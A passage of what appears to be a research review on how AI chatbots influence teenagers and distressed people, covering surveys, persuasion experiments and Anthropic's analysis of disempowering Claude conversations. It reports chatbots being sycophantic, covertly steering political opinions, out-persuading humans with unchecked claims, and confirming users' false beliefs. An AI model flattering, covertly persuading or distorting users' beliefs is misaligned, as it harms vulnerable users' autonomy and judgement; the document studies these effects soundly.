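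The 12- to 14-year-olds were also the only group that followed teenagers more than adults. In *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, Knoll, Leung and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 590 people. They found that younger participants in this task favoured teenagers' ratings only when those ratings were more cautious, meaning that the teenagers thought a situation was riskier than the participants did.

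Young people may be more open to influence because they are less sure of their own judgement. *Social learning across adolescence* (2022), a review, argues that this uncertainty leads them to use other people's opinions more. *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence* (2025) supports this with evidence that uncertainty falls with age. If this is right, teenagers are most open to influence on matters they know little about, such as a first relationship, and adults facing something unfamiliar may be similarly open to influence.

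Experiments on advice have found less difference between teenagers and adults. In *Consider the Source*, Lourenco, Decker and colleagues (2015) had 20 adolescents and 25 adults choose between coloured treasure chests and learn by trial and error which ones paid out most often. Two of the worse chests came with a recommendation, one from a supposed peer and one from an older adult. Both age groups continued to favour the chest the older adult recommended, and neither favoured the peer's. The experiment detected no difference between the age groups, but with so few participants it could reliably detect only a large one, of roughly 0.85 standard deviations.

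Teenagers also seem to be better than children at recognising bad advice. In *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice*, Moses-Payne, Habicht and colleagues (2021) showed 107 London schoolchildren crowds of aliens in two colours and asked which colour was more common. A "space advisor", who was right 70% of the time, then sometimes gave an opinion. Compared with 8- and 9-year-olds, 12- and 13-year-olds followed the advisor 0.48 standard deviations less, and 16- and 17-year-olds 0.57 less. The older groups followed the advisor less only when the advice was wrong. The researchers attribute this to a growing ability to tell when one's own answer is likely to be right. They did not test adults, so the experiment can't show whether that ability is fully developed by 17.

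In the experiment reported in *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts* (2014), adults were more persuadable than adolescents. Adults followed peers' advice to play safe, while adolescents tended to resist it. Both groups followed advice to take a risk, and adults then took more risks than adolescents did.

Outside the laboratory, peer influence looks small. A meta-analysis by Giletta and colleagues combined 60 studies that followed 47,423 young people over time, with an average starting age of 12.5. When peers' behaviour was one standard deviation higher at the start, a young person's own behaviour was about 0.08 standard deviations higher later, after accounting for their own earlier behaviour. *Distorted meta-analytic findings on peer influence*, a 2023 reanalysis, disputes that figure.

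None of these experiments shows whether a teenager would treat a chatbot more like a classmate or an older adult. This may depend on the subject. *Internal uncertainty impacts social information use in risky choice across adolescence* notes that peers seem to influence adolescents more on risks such as skating or binge drinking, while adults may have more influence on decisions about money.

### Stress and teenagers' judgement

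Evidence on stress in this age group is thin. In *Social Stress Increases Cortisol and Hampers Attention in Adolescents with Excess Weight*, adolescents made poorer decisions after a socially stressful task, whether or not they were overweight. But their cortisol was already falling by then, so the researchers doubted that acute stress was the cause and thought that being evaluated by other people might explain the result. The experiment did not test whether stressed teenagers believe more of what others tell them.

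Studies of social influence often leave out the young people most relevant to this report. Knoll and colleagues, for example, excluded museum visitors who reported depression, autism, epilepsy or any of several other conditions. This made the age groups easier to compare, but it means the percentages describe how much social influence sways a fairly healthy 13-year-old.

### How many teenagers turn to chatbots for support

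Surveys give very different answers, in large part because their wording differs. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked young Americans about advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, used a school survey in England that listed AI among many sources of mental health support, from websites to specialist services. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked American teenagers why they used chatbots, and Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* (2026) reports their results.

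| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in the US, November 2025 | Ever asking a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11 to 18, February to May 2025 | Using "AI/LLM platforms" for mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
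| Hinduja and Patchin, in Neuroscience News | 3,466 people aged 13 to 17 in the US | Reasons for using chatbots, among those who had used one | 49.2% of users sought emotional or mental health support |

A teenager who complained to ChatGPT about a bad day might well answer yes to the American question about advice and no to the English one about mental health support. Okechukwu and colleagues say their framing may have lowered their figure. Their survey also took place months earlier and asked only about the past year. Hinduja and Patchin's figure looks highest partly because it excludes teenagers who had never used a chatbot. Since 60.2% had used one, the figure is equivalent to about 30% of all teenagers surveyed.

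The American figure of 19.2% also includes young adults. Before weighting, 23 of 229 respondents aged 12 to 14 and 83 of 448 aged 15 to 17 had asked a chatbot for such advice, or about one in six of those under 18. Among those aged 18 to 21, 78 of 315 had done so. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025), an earlier survey by the same team, put the share of all 12- to 21-year-olds at 13.1% in early 2025. Use has probably grown since then, but the two surveys differed slightly in wording and recruitment.

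The charity Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions. This often-quoted figure uses a broad definition. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) explain in *I am here for you* that it counts general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT when teenagers use them to talk about their day or share feelings, as well as companion chatbots such as Replika.

Young people who use chatbots for support tend to have more difficulties than those who do not. In the English survey, use was more common among students who were often lonely, had symptoms of depression or anxiety, had ever self-harmed or sometimes lacked food at home. Of the 662 users, 92% had also received support elsewhere, for instance from family, friends, school or health services, and 52 had used only AI. Even so, 63% wanted more support.

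McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. So an adult who is already helping a teenager may not know what advice the teenager is getting from a chatbot.

In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, about 23% said a chatbot had made them feel manipulated or pressured, and 13-year-olds reported most kinds of bad experience more often than older teenagers. These answers depend on memory and interpretation. A teenager may feel pressured but keep their view, or change it without noticing any pressure.

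### Experiments with AI and minors

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much minors' beliefs changed when they talked with a language model. A few studies come close, but each leaves out something important.

Kim and colleagues had 284 American children aged 11 to 15 read two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, a warm, "relational" chatbot wrote that it cared and was proud of the student. In the other, a "transparent" chatbot gave similar advice in a plainer tone and pointed out that AI has no feelings. On a five-point scale, the children felt closer to the warm chatbot (3.62 against 2.83) and trusted it slightly more (3.95 against 3.64). Of those who expressed a preference, two-thirds chose the warm chatbot, 14% chose the plain one, and the rest liked both equally.

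Children who preferred the warm chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plain one, by about 4 and 6 points on scales with a standard deviation of 10. They did not have significantly more symptoms of depression. This is the closest thing to evidence that distressed teenagers are drawn to a more influential style, but it is a correlation, and the children only read someone else's conversation. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu and Wang, 2025) found in a survey of Chinese middle-school pupils that the more resilient ones trusted chatbots more, so trust does not simply rise with distress.

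*An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* reports a randomised experiment in which 404 teenagers aged 13 to 17 read about relationship problems and rated answers from parents and from language models. The models' answers scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for trustworthiness, help with coping and how likely the teenagers were to follow them. The researchers thought that parents often brushed feelings aside, while ordinary chatbots were too quick to agree and sometimes reinforced extreme views of the situation. The best answers acknowledged the feelings and then challenged the teenager's reading of events. However, the teenagers only said what they would do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

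Experiments with robots have measured how often people change their minds. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, had 40 Swedish students discuss eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits with a talking robot. The robot followed a script and argued for the wrong answer on two easy questions. When student and robot disagreed, the student switched to the robot's answer in 117 of 139 cases, including 34 of the 45 in which the robot was wrong. Students who knew more about circuits were no less likely to switch.

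On four questions that the robot answered correctly, students who had disagreed with it switched to its answer 94% of the time when it sounded certain and 71% of the time when it sounded uncertain. Stating uncertainty can therefore reduce influence, but here it also made students less likely to accept the right answer.

In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a smaller study by the same team (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 14 of 22 secondary students accepted a robot's wrong solution to a geometry problem, 11 of them after a debate. Neither experiment had an adult comparison group. The students in the first experiment averaged 17.7 years old, so some were probably adults. A question about circuits also matters less to most people than one about their friends or their future.

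### Why the gap persists and how to close it

Researchers usually need a parent's permission to study younger teenagers. The American survey could reach minors only through adults who already belonged to a research panel and agreed to let them take part. Needing permission is a particular problem because many young people keep their chatbot use secret, and a consent form may reveal it or deter them from taking part. The English survey let parents opt out children under 16 and let older students consent for themselves, which is one reason it could reach so many students.

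Ethics is a harder limit, because no responsible researcher would assign distressed 14-year-olds to a chatbot that tries to mislead them about something important. Online panels also pose practical problems. Kim and colleagues recruited parents and asked them to pass on a link, so it is difficult to be sure who answered.

Treatment research only partly fills the gap. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* (2026) found nine studies that measured health outcomes in children or teenagers. A Japanese trial of a chatbot for young people on psychiatric waiting lists ended early, and *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* discusses the trial's trouble keeping adolescents engaged. Treatment trials also measure whether a chatbot relieves symptoms, not whether it changes what a teenager believes. Company records could show real behaviour, but an analysis limited to adult accounts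 leaves out teenagers who gave their true age and counts as adults those who lied about it.

The older experiments offer a safe design. With an ethics board's approval, Lourenco and colleagues gave teenagers false advice about treasure chests and explained the deception afterwards. Researchers could run the same task on teenagers and adults with a language model as the adviser. Mixing right and wrong advice, as in the experiment with aliens, would let them distinguish teenagers who trust everything from those who trust selectively. They could also vary the chatbot's warmth or stated certainty.

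Researchers could study distress by recording how participants already feel instead of upsetting them. They could also use the Gudjonsson scale, which *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* describes as a valid measure for children aged 7 to 16. Such studies would need to be much larger than most existing ones. An experiment the size of Cota's, with 128 people, would probably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but researchers need nearly 400 people in each group to detect a fifth of a standard deviation. Tests with simulated teenagers avoid the risk to real ones, but they can show only how the chatbot behaves.

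When a company changes its default for teenagers, it could introduce the change for a random half of them first. It could then publish how many in each half came back, opened a helpline link or moved the conversation elsewhere, without releasing any conversations.

### Stricter defaults and the risk of driving teenagers away

There is reason to treat teenagers more cautiously even if not all of them are gullible. Young adolescents give more weight to other people's opinions, and those who seek support from chatbots are more likely to be lonely or anxious. Many do so without an adult knowing. Samaritans want companies to keep emotionally responsive companion chatbots away from minors altogether, and warn that simulated intimacy can deepen loneliness and make people wait longer before confiding in a real person.

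Chatbots do seem to help some young people. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025), a meta-analysis, found small-to-moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress among adolescents and young adults. Those studies tested chatbots as health interventions, but in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, the clinicians Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026) write that most teenagers use general-purpose products that nobody designed or validated for mental health. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) reports on an article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* that describes potential benefits from immediate, nonjudgmental guidance, as well as risks to how teenagers learn to handle relationships.

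Nobody appears to have measured whether strict defaults drive teenagers away from help. The English survey suggests that most would have someone else to turn to, but about 8% of those who used AI for support had used nothing else. A refusal could seriously harm them, and it may also harm a teenager who has parents and a school counsellor but has not managed to tell them anything.

The two sides are partly arguing about different restrictions. A chatbot can discuss a teenager's problem without claiming to care about them or pressing its own opinion, and it can encourage them to involve someone they trust. The plain chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment did much of this. The children rated it less helpful on average than the warm one (3.88 against 4.29), but the difference was not significant. Few chose it as their favourite, so some teenagers might leave for a warmer product. That risk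 seems easier to justify than the risk of refusing to discuss their distress.

Samaritans warn that suddenly removing a chatbot could harm people who have become attached to it. A 15-year-old who has confided in a companion chatbot for months may therefore need notice and help finding other support before a company restricts it.

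## Experiments on how far AI changes beliefs and choices

Experiments on AI persuasion in adults are much larger than those in teenagers, and many use the same models as popular chatbots. They show that AI can change what people say they believe, sometimes more than a skilled human can, and that most people report following its personal advice. The effects fade over months, and the evidence on real decisions is mixed. These experiments provide very little evidence about distress.

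### Following personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that AISI ran with 2,302 adults in the UK. Each person chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. They then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models at the time. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them came back and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

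The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three features that the system prompt could include or leave out: an emphasis on safety, a request for concrete steps, and the person's background and questionnaire answers. People in the ninth condition, the control group, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

Across the eight advice conditions, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two features made no clear difference.

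The 16-point gap does not measure how much AI changes behaviour. The control chatbot made fewer suggestions, and no group received advice from a person. Some people would probably have done what the chatbot suggested anyway. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and people in a study of advice may be inclined to say they followed it.

The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, the advice groups felt slightly worse than the people who had discussed hobbies, but this difference was gone by the follow-up. Roughly 6% to 8% of people in every condition, including the control, became noticeably more depressed or anxious, so the advice does not seem to have been the cause. Participants used a safer chatbot than ordinary ChatGPT, because a second model screened each reply and blocked potentially harmful advice to 22 of them.

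The trial's closest measure to distress was the severity of people's problems. People in the advice groups rated this themselves, and a language model also rated it from the transcripts. People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the advice. Those with very severe problems were the least likely, but 62% of them still said they had followed it. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious or irreversible consequences as advice with minor ones.

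The researchers measured severity rather than randomising it, so they cannot say that a severe problem makes people resist advice. People with severe problems may have received different advice, or advice that was harder to act on within three weeks. For example, if the chatbot told someone to see a therapist, that person might still have been on a waiting list. Having a severe problem is also not the same as being in distress.

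The trial by Luettgau and colleagues did not study users in crisis. They chose a single, structured conversation with members of the general public, partly for ethical reasons. They warn that their results are hard to apply to more vulnerable people who talk to chatbots over long periods.

### Advice that people liked but did not act on

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether advice changed a decision about real money. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some decided after a live chat with ChatGPT, some after a chat with another participant, and some without advice. Of the 572 participants, about 420 made a donation decision and the rest were the human advisers.

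People rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But average donations did not differ significantly. They were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few pounds.

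When they suggested a donation, the chatbot and the human advisers recommended almost the same amount, averaging £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for people. But when the researchers asked the model directly to make the decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the user's point of view in conversation.

This may also help explain AISI's figure of 75.6%. If a chatbot adapts its advice to what people already want, many will truthfully say they followed it, even though it did not change their plans.

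### Advice that takes the user's side

Agreeing with people may influence them by making them surer of views they already hold. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also found, in three experiments with 2,405 participants, that a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

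An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about conflicts based on posts to a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers picked cases in which forum members had decided the poster was in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the forum, and answered questions as if they were the poster.

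In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. They still thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that people rated the two chatbots as equally objective, so they do not seem to have noticed the sycophancy.

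Maier and colleagues object that Reddit is a poor source for comparing AI with people because its users tend to be argumentative. This weakens the 49% figure, but not the experiments, which compared one chatbot with another. The gap between AI and people also appears in Maier and colleagues' own transcripts of private chats, where 87% of chatbot advisers affirmed what the user wanted to do, compared with 47% of human advisers, who were ordinary people.

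The experiments measured what people intended to do and did not track whether anyone apologised. These two experiments also had no group without a chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people doubt themselves.

Sycophancy had much the same effect after the researchers accounted for people's personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. They take this as a sign that anyone can be susceptible. But they asked participants for fairly minor conflicts to keep distress low, and the sycophantic chatbot defended people's behaviour towards others. The results therefore do not show what happens when someone describes themselves as a failure and a chatbot agrees.

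### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A chatbot can influence people much more when it is instructed to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

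To give the human experts a good chance, the researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered cash prizes of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, AI moved people an average of 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. The table shows the results for the human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
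|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
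| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very poor at recognizing false information from their partner.

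This suggests that a chatbot could have less influence by writing shorter answers with fewer claims. The experiment did not test this with chatbots that were only trying to inform, but a long reply full of reasons to accept or refuse a loan could have a similar effect on someone too tired to check them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus after talking to the AI and 6.6 points more after talking to a canvasser. Maier and colleagues found a different result, probably because they asked their AI only for advice, while Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to raise money. The amounts at stake also differed greatly.

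After five to ten months, when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Even if a change in opinion fades in this way, someone who signs a loan agreement after one persuasive conversation still owes the money.

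### Hidden and open persuasion

People in most persuasion experiments discuss the topic because researchers pay them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to bring it up. The researchers built an app similar to ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was to mention the subject in passing when it fitted naturally, at most once per relevant conversation.

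After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary app and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

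Most of the difference seems to be due to a lack of opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of people in the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the subject of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the app's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even so, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But lack of exposure does not explain the whole difference, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them.

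An earlier test in the same app had a similar result. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. People were more open to influence when the conversation was already about the subject.

This makes the result less reassuring for users in distress than for voters. Someone who asks a chatbot about a loan or a breakup has already raised the subject, so a biased chatbot could start steering them immediately. They may also return to it for days. The experiment with voters does not show how much hidden steering would affect such a decision, because few people have as much at stake in a question about basic income.

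### Trust in an assistant that is wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a chatbot that gives bad advice, in four experiments using questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI, that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

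In the third experiment, with 420 students, the AI was either right about all the first four questions or wrong about all of them. For the fifth, the researchers chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

| Whether students learned the correct answers as they went | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
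|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much more sceptical of the AI that had been wrong. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, where the student was unsure about the last question, the AI persuaded them about 89% of the time regardless of its record.

Outside the laboratory, people often get feedback late or never. The person with the loan offer might not learn for months whether the advice was sound, and even then could not be sure how things would have gone otherwise.

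Trust in the AI started high and fell only when people saw that it was wrong. In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, people adopted the answer given by AI advisers 83% of the time and the answer given by human advisers 65% of the time. Arguments also made the AI more persuasive. In the third experiment, it changed 42% of final answers when it held a conversation, but only 17% when it just stated which answer was correct.

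The students in the first three experiments also completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, a questionnaire about lasting traits. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded, mainly because people who dislike effortful thinking were easier to persuade. Students who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade about it. Because the scale measures lasting traits, it cannot show whether the same person is easier to persuade when distressed.

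In every experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who were less sure of their answer were easier to persuade. When they were about 50% confident, the AI was roughly as successful with false answers as with true ones. At 90% confidence, it did about 17 percentage points better when it argued for the truth. If anxiety lowers people's confidence, as Gino and colleagues reported, it may especially weaken their resistance to false advice. Jones and colleagues did not test this, and their participants had no financial or emotional stake in the answers.

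They also found that AI advisers that flattered someone in their first message had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading that person. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so this is a correlation. AISI's trial found a similar link between flattery and following advice, although its overall measure of sycophancy showed no such link.

### Dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs

Persuasion can also help people. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such conversations, which is larger than the effect of the open conversation about basic income in their own study.

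These results matter for low-influence conduct because a chatbot that never challenged anyone would leave false beliefs uncorrected. Someone who wrongly thinks they have no right to appeal an eviction, for instance, needs the chatbot to correct them clearly. The chatbot can still let them decide what to do next.

But language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories, according to a later paper by Costello and other researchers that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Whether persuasion helps people therefore depends on whether the claims are true and what the person who set up the chatbot wants, and users may be unable to judge either.

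The conspiracy trials also do not show that a chatbot could argue someone out of believing they are a burden. Many claims about a conspiracy can be checked against evidence, but this belief is partly a feeling, and trying to win the argument might leave the person feeling unheard. None of the experiments described here tested whether a chatbot could persuade a person in crisis to contact a helpline, which would be another form of helpful persuasion.

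### A chatbot with access to heart rates

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot information about people's bodies while it tried to persuade them. Twenty-four volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which argued against their opinions on everyday topics such as social media and the cost of living. In two of the four, the model received the measurements after each turn. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through.

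When the chatbot had access to the bodily signals, people moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations (53%), compared with 12 of 46 (26%) without them. These figures exclude three conversations in which people started with a neutral opinion. The average shift was also about 0.6 points larger with the signals, on a seven-point scale.

The experiment cannot show that the chatbot detected when people were vulnerable and took advantage of it. Whenever the model received the signals, it also received instructions to infer the person's emotional state and adapt its tone, and otherwise it received neither. The instructions could therefore have caused some of the effect, even if the model misread the signals. To separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions, researchers could give another group's chatbot the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate.

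The team ran a preliminary check on how the chatbot wrote. Judges almost always saw signs that it had adapted to emotion when it had both the signals and the instructions, compared with 15% of the time with instructions alone and 3% with signals alone. Both therefore seem to have shaped the replies, but the check did not measure persuasion or whether the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly.

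The chatbot was more persuasive with the signals, and it also asked fewer questions and made more statements. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the signals, and the conversations were slightly shorter. This fits the idea that asking questions is a gentler way to help someone decide, but the researchers did not vary the number of questions separately. Each person also discussed a different topic in each conversation, and some topics may have been easier to argue about.

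The effect of telling people about the sensing is even harder to judge. Before being told, participants rated the chatbot with signals 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.3 points and no longer significant. But the conversations after disclosure always came second, when people may have been tired or used to the chatbot's methods. There was also no clear sign that their opinions became harder to change after disclosure.

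Most importantly for the question of distress, the researchers varied the information the chatbot received about people's bodies but not how stressed people were. Excitement or the effort of arguing, as well as stress, can cause a faster heartbeat.

### Whether distress increases AI's influence

None of these experiments tested whether distress makes people easier for AI to influence. To test this, researchers would need to randomly vary people's distress and compare how much the same chatbot influenced them. AISI's trial came closest by recording how severe people's problems were, but Luettgau and colleagues say it would be ethically very difficult to vary severity deliberately.

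The indirect evidence is mixed. People who are unsure of themselves are easier to persuade, and distress may make people less sure. But in AISI's trial, people with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow advice, and in some memory experiments, stress made people less likely to accept false details. Developers therefore have reason to limit a chatbot's influence over everyone, but these experiments do not show that distressed users need more protection from persuasion than others.

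Researchers could safely test the effects of mild stress by randomly assigning volunteers to the Trier Social Stress Test or a calm task, then having them all discuss questions with an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong. Mixing right and wrong advice, as Moses-Payne and colleagues did in their experiment with schoolchildren, would show whether stress made people worse at judging advice or more open to influence in general.

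To study severe distress, researchers could recruit people who are already distressed along with people who are not, and randomly vary how the chatbot behaves. One version might recommend a safe course of action, while another asks questions and sets out options. They could then test whether the recommendation had more effect on the distressed group. If the two groups were equal in size, detecting a difference in effect between them would take about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size across everyone.

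Such a trial could show whether the same chatbot steers distressed users more than others. It would not prove that distress caused any difference, since distressed people may also be lonelier or short of sleep, but developers can choose a default without knowing the cause.

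## Records of real conversations and individual cases

Researchers cannot recruit people in a suicidal crisis for an experiment on persuasion, but companies can analyse what such people already write to chatbots. Company figures suggest that serious distress appears in a small share of conversations but involves a very large number of people. In the largest analysis, replies that could mislead someone were more common in conversations with vulnerable users. This does not establish that vulnerable people are easier to influence, and the records rarely show what anyone did afterwards. Families and their lawyers have made some of that information public for a few people who died.

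### How often Claude might mislead people or decide for them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often a chatbot might disempower people, meaning leave them less in control of their own lives. They analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude during one week in December 2025. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or the University of Toronto. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to judgements that do not reflect their own values, or leads them to act against those values.

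A chatbot could assure the person with the loan offer, without evidence, that the lender is honest, which would distort their beliefs. It could tell them that a decent person never borrows from family, and they might adopt that judgement although they do not really share it. Or it could write an angry message to their landlord, which they send unchanged and later regret.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly believes or values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment, that is, whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it to get through the day, and being vulnerable.

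A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on every measure. Software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. This category includes replies that confirm a delusion or present invented information as fact. In its summary of the research, Anthropic gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for severe distortion of value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to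 distort beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

The problem was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software. When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily with something they had suggested, and rarely by inventing facts. For example, users asked whether they were right about a partner's motives, and Claude claimed a certainty it could not have had. In the persuasion experiments, the chatbot usually had instructions to change people's minds, whereas in these conversations people mostly started with a belief and came away with a stronger version of it.

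Some conversations showed signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, and most of them kept believing it. In another 0.018%, they had acted in a way that seemed to go against their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because regret counts only if the person returns to the same conversation and mentions it. But they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check these ratings against, so false alarms could also have raised the figures.

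### Whether vulnerability increased the risk

Conversations were more likely to have moderate or severe potential for disempowerment when the user seemed more vulnerable. Among conversations with that potential, signs of actual harm were also more common when the user was more vulnerable. At first sight, this is the link between distress and influence that the experiments did not test.

Part of the link may come from the way the researchers measured it. The same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the risk in the conversation from the same transcript. A desperate message could have led it to rate the reply more harshly.

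The definitions also overlap. The instructions described vulnerability as a "compromised capacity for full autonomy" that makes a person more susceptible to harm or disempowerment through AI. A user could therefore be rated highly vulnerable for seeming to let the chatbot think for them, which is close to what the other ratings measured. The instructions for rating distorted beliefs called for more strictness when the stakes were high, with mental health crises among the examples. So the same flattering reply could count as mild for someone choosing a film and moderate for someone in crisis. That may be a sensible way to judge danger, but it guarantees some correlation between danger and distress.

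The researchers also did not isolate a cause. Vulnerable people may talk more about relationships, where Claude made more of these mistakes with all users, and they may have longer conversations, giving a bad pattern more time to develop. The signs of actual harm are slightly harder to explain away, because the model had to find explicit evidence, such as a user stating that they had sent a message. But someone who confides in a chatbot about a crisis may be more likely to report back on what they did.

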